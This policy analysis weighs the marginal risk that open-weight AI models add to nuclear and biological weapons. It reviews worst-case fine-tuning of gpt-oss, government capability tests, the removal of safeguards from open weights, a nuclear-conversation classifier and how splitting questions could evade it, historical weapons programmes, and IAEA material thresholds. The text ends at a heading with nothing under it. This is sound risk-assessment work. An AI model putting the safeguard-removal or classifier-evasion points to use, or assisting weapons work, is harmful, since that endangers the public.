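Laboratory trials cannot keep up with every release, so developers and governments rely mainly on written and computer-based tests. OpenAI used such tests before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

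The altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing. It was also worse than o3 at hacking.

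OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, an already public open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

These results put the marginal uplift of gpt-oss close to zero against both baselines. The comparison with other open models may even overstate the uplift, because Wallace and colleagues did not alter those models in the same way, and the models could probably have scored higher if they had. But OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues admit that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The study did not cover nuclear weapons.

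CAISI's evaluations are also useful because the agency has repeated them as Chinese open-weight models have improved. In 2025 its parent agency, NIST, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was still behind GPT-5 and the even older Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering, but ahead of every earlier open-weight model.

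The newer evaluations show how much the uplift from one release can vary by subject. In July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5 per cent on a set of olympiad-level science problems, against 73.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79.0 for the closed GPT-5.5. Each score had a margin of error of about three points, so GLM-5.2 added nothing measurable in science to the best open-weight baseline. In hacking, by contrast, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. They did not test K3 in other fields, so their assessment does not measure what it adds in biology or nuclear physics.

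GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

When CAISI measured ability, it ran the American models without their external filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That is the right way to compare skill, and it gives a suitable baseline for a major power that has its own models. But these comparisons leave out the refusals that a malicious user of the public versions would face.

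In a separate test of safeguards, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of that detail may have been useless or wrong. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, but a determined user could remove them, sometimes at little cost. NTIA's *Public Safety* cites researchers who removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance.

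### Whether small gains add up

Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but they warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release clearly raising the risk. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

If each release is compared only with the best open-weight model already available, small increases in risk can compound into a large one. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a quarter over that baseline. Ten successive releases that each raise the chance by a fifth would all pass, but together they would multiply it by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2. An attacker who began with a 1 per cent chance of success would then have about a 6 per cent chance.

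NTIA's third condition has the same weakness because it compares future models with those already released. The agency seems to have been aware of this, since it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

If nine models in a series are already public, withholding the tenth would prevent only the risk that the tenth adds, and would sacrifice all of its benefits. This is a good argument for a developer deciding on a single release, but a weaker one for a government, which is choosing a rule for the whole series and could have stopped it at the third model. A government needs a fixed baseline, such as web search without AI, and a limit on the total risk that models add above it. Even then, a limit that binds only some developers would achieve little if others kept publishing.

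Sceptics make a different objection, that test scores exaggerate how much a model helps in practice. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be so in biology because experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner would not think to use, and because a beginner often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. SecureBio, which writes many such tests, describes in *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) shifting its focus from whether a model knows biology to whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

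The two arguments are compatible. If scores overstate practical help, each release matters less than it seems, but the gains can still accumulate. Suppose that only a third of each 20 per cent gain carries over into practice. Ten releases would still nearly double the attacker's chance of success. The sceptics would be entirely right only if practical help stopped growing while scores kept rising.

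That could happen if success depended on something a model cannot supply. Suppose a group has a 1 in 200 chance of obtaining an essential material, whatever advice it gets, and a 1 in 10 chance of doing the rest of the work correctly. Its chance of success is 1 in 2,000. A perfect adviser for the rest of the work would raise this tenfold, to 1 in 200, and no later model could raise it further without also making the material easier to get. Hong and colleagues could not have found such a limit in their trial, because they supplied the laboratory and the materials.

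## Nuclear weapon knowledge and the information already public

Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon has been public for decades, so a new open-weight model should be judged by what it adds to that information. How much it adds depends on which kind of knowledge a would-be builder still lacks.

Published information about nuclear weapons is available in textbooks, journals, histories and declassified reports. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, describes the basic science of nuclear weapons as rather simple and well documented. A language model can find the relevant passages and explain them to a reader who would struggle with the originals, though a patient reader could get the same facts more slowly from a library.

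Classified information includes weapon design details, measurements from nuclear tests, and the computer codes that laboratories have checked against those tests. A model might reproduce some of this information if its training data included leaked documents, or it might derive some from public physics. Its user would have trouble telling a correct deduction from a plausible mistake, because the data needed to check it are also classified.

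Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so documents cannot effectively store or transfer it. A model can describe how a skilled machinist works, but the user would still need practice to do the same work.

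### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, when only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to find out how far someone could get using only published information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because of the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb.

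The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The weapon had to have a "militarily significant" yield, enough for a small number of them to change a small nation's foreign relations. The designers could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression gave anything away. After about three person-years of work, they finished their report in December 1966, and they held a hypothetical test the following April. They considered the design credible without a real test.

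Government reviewers blacked out the conclusions, so the public record does not show whether the device would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, cites surviving fragments of a critique by two Livermore scientists. They found that the laboratory's own codes, which the designers had not been allowed to use, gave different values for two of the designers' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. But Dobson recalled decades later that a senior colleague had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein finds that phrase too vague to settle much. His own guess, which he admits is a hunch, is a few kilotons at most.

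Records in the National Security Archive's collection suggest that the design would have worked. A State Department notice describes it as workable, and the introduction to the designers' later briefings presents the experiment as a success. But the official who wrote the notice had attended one of those briefings, so the notice may not be independent evidence, and "success" may only mean that three newcomers had produced a design that looked credible.

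The experiment is also weaker evidence about what ordinary people could do than it first appears. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report has a section on possible security leaks they noticed there and in the open literature.

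The report's cost estimates have had less attention than the design, but they matter more here. The report estimated that the plants needed to produce the plutonium would cost $60 million to build, perhaps $600 million in today's money, and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. If that means 300 people, one year of production would take a hundred times as much labour as the whole design did. The experiment did not test these estimates, since nobody in it made any nuclear material or built a weapon.

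Most of the designers' work was reading, calculating and choosing between approaches, and a language model could speed up all of it. For a state that can hire good physicists, this would save less than three person-years in a programme that employs hundreds of people. A group without physicists would save much more, but it would be less able to judge the result. Even Dobson and Selden, who were good physicists, may have been too confident in the yield they predicted.

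### The Progressive case

In 1979 the writer Howard Morland tried to explain the hydrogen bomb to readers of *The Progressive*, a small American magazine. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Morland and his editors said that his facts were already public. The government replied that some were not, and that even harmless facts could become dangerous when combined.

In March 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the main concepts in Morland's article did not appear in the public literature, and Judge Robert Warren agreed. Warren added that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise what was relevant and make the right guesses.

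Warren did not think the article was a set of instructions. Building the weapon would take a large industrial base and a team of resourceful scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he worried that the article might save a medium-sized nation time by helping it avoid blind alleys. He gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction made what later looked like an elementary oversight. No physicist anywhere noticed it for about a year.

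The injunction ended after other newspapers published the information and the government abandoned the case. The magazine printed the article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU.

Warren's reasoning is the best precedent for worrying about what language models do with public information. Morland showed that a person without access to secrets could add something by selecting and combining facts, and a model can do similar work for anyone who asks. OpenAI saw the same danger when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. It said a key risk was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information, shortening the user's research (quoted in Pan and Cheng, 2025, *Unleashing AI for Peace*).

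The case does not show that such help spreads weapons. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Since then, only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2017, have announced hydrogen bomb tests, and experts dispute India's claim. This is weak evidence that publication did no harm, because few governments were trying to build the bomb and nobody knows whether the article saved any of them time. But if the missing ideas had been the main obstacle, more countries would probably have built one.

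### Skill that documents do not carry

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the bomb. They conclude that if governments stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers trained no successors, the world would have uninvented them in an important though qualified sense. A government that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the old documents.

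The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated this kind of work. As the two sociologists recounted in The Independent, they expected the difficulty to be in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had not taken seriously enough.

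Later programmes had more documents to work from, but these helped less than one might expect. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in a CIA journal, reviews several of these programmes. The Soviet Union had papers from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and still took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. However, much of that time went on creating a nuclear industry, so the delay does not show how much missing skill slowed the work. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, failed in its first two nuclear tests. One of the explosions was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. But Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, and a cautious copy of an existing design might have worked.

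A stronger example is Pakistan. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. This help seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme. If the reports are right, a state with a proven design and the uranium still had to learn how to build the weapon.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He writes that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

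An AI model could shorten some of this. Bajema and Zarka expect models to record experts' insights and suggest ways to fix faults, but not to replace the dexterity and judgement of an experienced technician. Equipment can also replace some skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which once depended on the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. That machine exists because thousands of laboratories wanted it, and there is no comparable market for parts used only in nuclear weapons.

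The historical evidence also comes from states that wanted reliable weapons, while a terrorist group could settle for much less. Wellerstein notes that an explosion far too small to interest an army could still cause enough death and chaos for a terrorist's purposes. Selden, the Nth Country designer, said after the September 2001 attacks that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, which rules out most groups but not all.

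### How much better design help could change

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why improving one of the steps needed to make a nuclear weapon may do little. Suppose a group has a 0.01 chance of obtaining nuclear material, a 0.5 chance of producing a workable design once it has the material, and a 0.3 chance of building the weapon once it has both.

chance of success = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0015

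If a model raises the chance of a workable design to 0.9, the overall probability rises to 0.0027. Raising that chance to 1 would increase the overall probability only to 0.003, twice the original figure.

The total can at most double because the group is assumed to have already had an even chance of finding a workable design. If the group had started with a chance of 0.05, a perfect design would multiply the total by 20, but only to 0.003.

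Defenders of the claim have a stronger argument, that a general-purpose model would help with more than design. It could also translate manuals, plan the work, find the cause of a failed step and suggest how to approach suppliers. Small improvements across the whole project can help more than perfecting one part.

| What the model improves | Material | Design | Construction | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
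| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |
| Design | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0027 |
| Design, to perfection | 0.01 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0030 |
| All three steps | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.00675 |

In the last row, the model adds only half a percentage point to the chance of getting material, but a group's overall chance of success is 4.5 times higher than without the model. More groups might also try if the project looked easier. The chance that at least one group succeeds rises from about 1.5 per cent with ten groups and no model to nearly 10 per cent with 15 groups and a model that helps at every step.

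The arithmetic in that reply is sound, but the reply needs evidence that models help with material and construction, where the obstacles are mostly physical. The assumption about extra attempts is also doubtful. Bajema and Zarka point out that armed groups compare weapons of mass destruction with conventional weapons, which are much easier to acquire and control, and that few groups have acted on their interest in weapons of mass destruction. A group that tried only because of a chatbot might also be less competent than the groups that were trying anyway.

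Help with other steps, such as design, is worth more to a government that can produce its own nuclear material, because that government is far more likely to obtain the material. But a government with the scientists and industry to produce it can usually find people to work on a design as well, so it tends to need design help less than other actors do.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a fuller model of nuclear terrorism in 2006. It accounts for how many groups are trying and how often, and multiplies their chances of acquiring a weapon or material, turning it into a working bomb and delivering it. With one set of values he considered plausible, it gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or about 3.4 per cent a year. At the success rate of 0.0015 used above, producing that much risk would take about 23 attempts a year, even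 if every finished bomb reached its target.

The two sets of inputs differ widely, and nobody has the data to choose confidently between them. Bunn's figure implied odds of better than two to one against an attack in the following decade, so the fact that none occurred hardly refutes it. His model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting attacks. In both calculations, making nuclear material harder to get reduces the risk in proportion, however good the group's adviser is.

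### Nuclear tests of AI models

Testing what models can do would be the best way to replace invented numbers. Anthropic has worked on such tests since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts, working in a top secret computing environment, tried to extract dangerous information from Claude 3 Sonnet and later from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in such an environment.

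Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says that the company does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 model, reports that the company tested the model on unclassified questions and concluded that it could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It also warns that OpenAI had no access to classified information and so could not assess some of the steps in developing them. All of these models are now well behind the best open-weight ones.

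US law makes it difficult for outside researchers to check whether a model can design a nuclear weapon. The law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they used only public sources, which is why the Nth Country designers needed security clearances. A researcher who got a model to produce a sound design could not lawfully publish the result, and without a clearance could not find out whether the design was sound.

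Tests that use only public information don't require graders with clearances, but they mostly measure whether a model knows what an actor could have looked up. It is more important to test whether a model can go beyond the public record, and only people with clearances can grade that test. In biology, by contrast, researchers have published success rates from a laboratory trial for others to criticise.

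Open weights make official testing easier in one respect, because the NNSA can download an open-weight model and examine it on its own computers without the developer's cooperation.

### Why a classifier does not follow the weights

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier developed with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). The classifier is a separate AI system that scans conversations with Claude and distinguishes discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy from those that suggest an interest in building a weapon.

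According to Anthropic, when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build a classifier, the agency could not share its classified knowledge and the company could not share its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated artificial prompts to test it, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

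In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly. Since its only errors were dangerous prompts that it missed, one can work out what share of the prompts were dangerous:

3.8% ÷ 5.2% = about 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that flagged none of those 80 could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. That would matter a great deal in practice, because hardly anyone who discusses nuclear matters with a chatbot is building a bomb. If 10 in every 100,000 such conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would flag about a thousand harmless conversations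 along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a portion of real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step that examines flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, so their detection is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions.

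The classifier can work only where Anthropic runs it, because it is separate from Claude's weights and acts on conversations that pass through the company's servers. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other AI companies, and a firm that hosts open-weight models for paying customers could install something similar. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can leave out the classifier, even if the developer publishes one with the weights.

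Pan and Cheng wrote after DeepSeek released its models in early 2025. Their main argument against relying on existing controls is that no one can detect misuse or enforce guardrails when a model runs on local hardware. They write that such a model would be "the perfect assistant" for a non-state actor seeking a weapon of mass destruction.

They are right about oversight, and it may matter more than the information does. A terrorist could learn little about nuclear weapons from either kind of model, but asking a closed model could attract attention, while a downloaded one can be used in private. But "perfect assistant" goes too far. As evidence of what models add, they cite OpenAI's remark about GPT-4 finding public information and exercises in which models helped people identify dangerous pathogens. Neither shows that a model can supply the skill or the material for a nuclear weapon.

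### What specialists expect

With so little public testing, assessments rely more on expert opinion than they should. Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting expert opinion for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency through interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and its allies.

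The study concludes that over the following five to ten years AI will speed up weapons programmes but not make them possible for everyone. In the nuclear field, respondents expected AI to help with simulation, manufacturing and running enrichment plants, but were sceptical that it would help with the most specialised parts of a weapon. Bajema and Zarka stress that AI cannot produce nuclear material and that an actor has to master every stage, so help with the early stages may not lead to a weapon.

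They also stress the importance of training data, because the most useful examples of nuclear weapon design are classified. A state can train a model on its own secret records, if it has any, but an armed group has to use a publicly available model and may not recognise its errors. Many of the experts thought that anyone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

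The study is less clear about who gains most. It says that states with strong technical expertise have the most to gain, but also that advanced nuclear states have little use for AI in design because they have already optimised their weapons. Both can be true if the main beneficiary is a country with competent engineers but no nuclear weapons. The weaker-state version of the claim is about such a country, which is also among the actors for whom an open release makes the most difference.

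Bajema and Zarka assume at one point that actors will have to get past the guardrails on leading models, but someone with downloaded weights can remove those guardrails. Their sample is small, and people who have spent their careers on physical barriers may overrate them. In the biology trial, however, experts made the opposite mistake, expecting far more from AI than it delivered. Bajema and Zarka also warn that better robots, or models that mastered the underlying sciences, could reduce the need for tacit knowledge, and that their assessment could soon be out of date.

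### Why biology is different

Bajema and Zarka contrast the nuclear field with biology, where weapons work overlaps much more with ordinary commerce. Universities, start-ups and drug companies use many of the same techniques and machines a bioweapons maker would need, and some firms make DNA to order. Nuclear weapons depend on material that governments guard and supply chains they heavily regulate.

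The chain shows how much this matters. Suppose a biological project had the same chances as the nuclear one for design and construction, but a 0.5 chance of obtaining the materials.

chance of success = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075

Raising the chance of a workable design from 0.5 to 0.9 would now bring the total to 0.135. This is still a 1.8-fold increase, but the gain is 6 percentage points, compared with 0.12 of a percentage point in the nuclear case. The same improvement in advice does 50 times as much harm because easier access to materials gives more people a chance to use it.

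Biology has barriers too. The experts in the study emphasised that living organisms behave unpredictably and that growing, stabilising and spreading them takes practical skill, which most of the novices in the laboratory trial lacked. Still, a lack of good advice is more likely to be the obstacle in biology than in nuclear work, so evidence that a model helps with pathogens does not show that it helps with bombs.

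## Obtaining nuclear material and hiding a weapons programme

A state that wants plutonium or highly enriched uranium can produce it in plants that are expensive and hard to conceal. An armed group would have to steal the material or get it from someone who has it. An open-weight model can therefore bring either much closer to a bomb only by helping with production, theft or concealment.

### How much material a weapon takes

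The IAEA plans its inspections around a unit called the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Because the 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235, a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is 25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42 kg.

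People often take these figures for the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that they are not, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, though it is already short of money.

A state that has the material may need little more time. The glossary estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, or one to three months if the state starts from spent reactor fuel. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

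Inspectors begin with accounting. They compare the material they measure with the amount that the records imply:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

Measurement errors limit what material accounting can reveal at large plants. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so repeated small removals might not show up in the accounts. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and laboratory samples. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

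The IAEA has no guards, and national governments are responsible for protecting nuclear material from theft. The strictest international category of protection starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, both well below a significant quantity.

### Whether AI could help a thief

In the second half of 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation brought nuclear security specialists and AI developers together to discuss whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, partnered with the Center and funded the work. They held two online meetings and consulted other experts separately. The discussions did not cover the technical details of weapons.

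*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that the experts expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. The civil nuclear industry publishes a great deal of information in licence applications, environmental reviews and court cases. Few people could read and combine it all, but a model might do so quickly and identify a poorly protected site. The experts also thought a model could write code to break into computer systems, or convincing messages to deceive staff or recruit an insider. But at the most dangerous sites, an attacker would probably still have to get inside.

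Some of the experts doubted how much of this was new, since software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models appeared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. It describes access to material as a greater obstacle than knowledge, and suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what models can do.

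Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection. Suppose there are four, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each.

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent

If better planning raised each chance to 40 per cent, the total would more than triple, to about 2.6 per cent. An insider who could get the attacker past three of the layers would raise the total to 30 per cent even without better planning. Help with recruiting insiders could therefore matter more than help with reading documents, though there is no public evidence of how well a model would help with recruitment.

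Case Lackner and Kara recommend that the two communities set up regular informal channels for sharing sensitive information. They also want nuclear operators to update their security as AI changes instead of working through a fixed checklist. They say operators should take more care over what they publish, plan for physical and computer attacks together, check suppliers more closely and train staff to recognise AI-generated deception.

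They conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear industry, partly because anyone can disable an open-weight model's safeguards. The reasoning is sound, although the conclusion is convenient for the AI companies behind the funder. A developer can't stop a downloaded model from reading a site's public documents, but the site's operator can publish less and the government can add guards. The project's weakness is that it collected opinions and did not measure how much a model improves anyone's planning.

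### Secret programmes before AI

States have hidden nuclear work without AI, and their record is the baseline for judging what a model would add. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme before its discovery in 1991. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses that three undeclared Iranian sites were part of an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

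The best-known case of secret procurement is the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and details of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using companies in several countries to hide who the buyers were. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later and handed over drawings of a nuclear weapon.

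For about 15 years, the network found suppliers, disguised customers and passed on designs, which is much of what people now fear AI will make possible. An AI model might have helped with the paperwork, but the network relied mainly on personal contacts and on companies willing to make or ship the parts.

The experience of two of the network's customers suggests that a model might help more once a government has the equipment. Libya had money, designs and crates of parts, but never got an enrichment plant working. Iran did, although it obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Iran had more engineers, but it also had more time, since Libya started buying centrifuges about ten years later. If engineers made the difference, good technical advice would most help a government like Libya's, with equipment that its own staff couldn't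 get to work.

### How AI could help to hide a programme or find one

A government buying parts through front companies must keep its cover story consistent. A model could draft letters in several languages and check that orders, invoices and company histories agree. It could also generate false operating records for a plant. The IAEA's glossary lists falsified records among the ways to conceal a diversion, along with dummy fuel and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. Forged records must still match the seals, camera footage and samples, which a model cannot change by itself.

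Engineering help from AI models could reduce a state's need for secret purchases. Allison and Herzog suggest that models might help a state design enrichment plants and, together with 3D printing, make parts that it now has to buy. Customs officers would then have fewer shipments to notice. But the state would still need suitable printers, people to run them and metals to print with.

The same models could also help those trying to detect a weapons programme. Intelligence agencies already use software to look for suspicious patterns in trade, shipping and financial records. AI can compare satellite images over time, and infrared sensors can show heat from a building that is supposed to be empty. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. In one method, inspectors compare a plant's actual behaviour with a digital twin, a computer model of how the plant should behave. Software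 can also pick out the few minutes of camera footage that a person should watch.

Allison and Herzog report that AI cannot yet reliably find nuclear sites in images unaided, partly because states disguise the sites. They add that inspection agencies may take years to adopt a promising method because of secrecy, testing requirements and governments' concerns about sovereignty.

Inspectors' lack of access may be the larger problem. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but had not let inspectors visit by November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors could no longer verify the location or state of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’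 towards inspections* gives the enrichment level as 60 per cent. If that applies to the whole stockpile, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran put this material out of the inspectors' sight by no longer admitting them to the bombed sites after Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, and it did not need AI to do so.

### Allison and Herzog's race between hiding and finding

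Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) and report that new technologies are undermining confidence that anyone will find a secret weapons programme. Allison and Herzog try to work out when technologies for hiding a programme might overtake those for detecting it. In their model, hiding starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50. Because commercial demand drives much of the technology for hiding, its score rises quickly before levelling off at 120. Detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments tend to pay for it after a crisis.

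The gap between the scores determines the chance that a secret programme is found:

gap = hiding score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of finding a programme changes abruptly as the detection and hiding scores cross. It is 98 per cent if detection is 10 points ahead, 55 per cent if the scores are level, and 12 per cent if hiding is 10 points ahead.

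Allison and Herzog assume that about ten capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, or one attempt every 20 years on average. In some scenarios, governments make three large investments in detection within six years. In others, states start up to four times as many programmes once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

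| Initial doubling time for hiding | Ordinary detection | Large investments in detection | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large investments, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that investing in detection can contain the risk if AI progresses moderately. If it progresses very fast, they think controls on exports and model weights, or reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons, would achieve more than detection. They want international export controls to cover open-weight models that users could adapt for weapons work.

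This conclusion depends largely on the numbers they chose. Even with the large investments, the detection score stops at 82, while the hiding score can approach 120, so hiding must eventually overtake detection unless governments invest again. By their formula, this happens after about a year and a half in the fastest case and about 10.3 years in the slowest. The slowest case looks almost free of risk because the calculation stops at ten years.

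The starting scores are also doubtful. They put detection 30 points ahead, so under the formula a secret programme is practically certain to be found today, which is hard to reconcile with inspectors' failure in Iraq. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to organise analysis, not a prediction, and the web page for their simulation carries a similar warning. The model is still useful for showing that early improvements in detection can be worth more than larger ones made later.

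The hiding score is weak evidence of the effect of an open release, because it combines closed models, open-weight models, 3D printing and machine tools. A country could score highly on all of these and still lack uranium or a place to enrich it.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that states could easily absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, because skill requirements and weak institutions slowed the adoption of earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. This answers the worry about learning to use a model, but it is weaker evidence that the same people could run an enrichment plant, which is much harder to practise on than a drone.

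### What open weights add for a state with engineers

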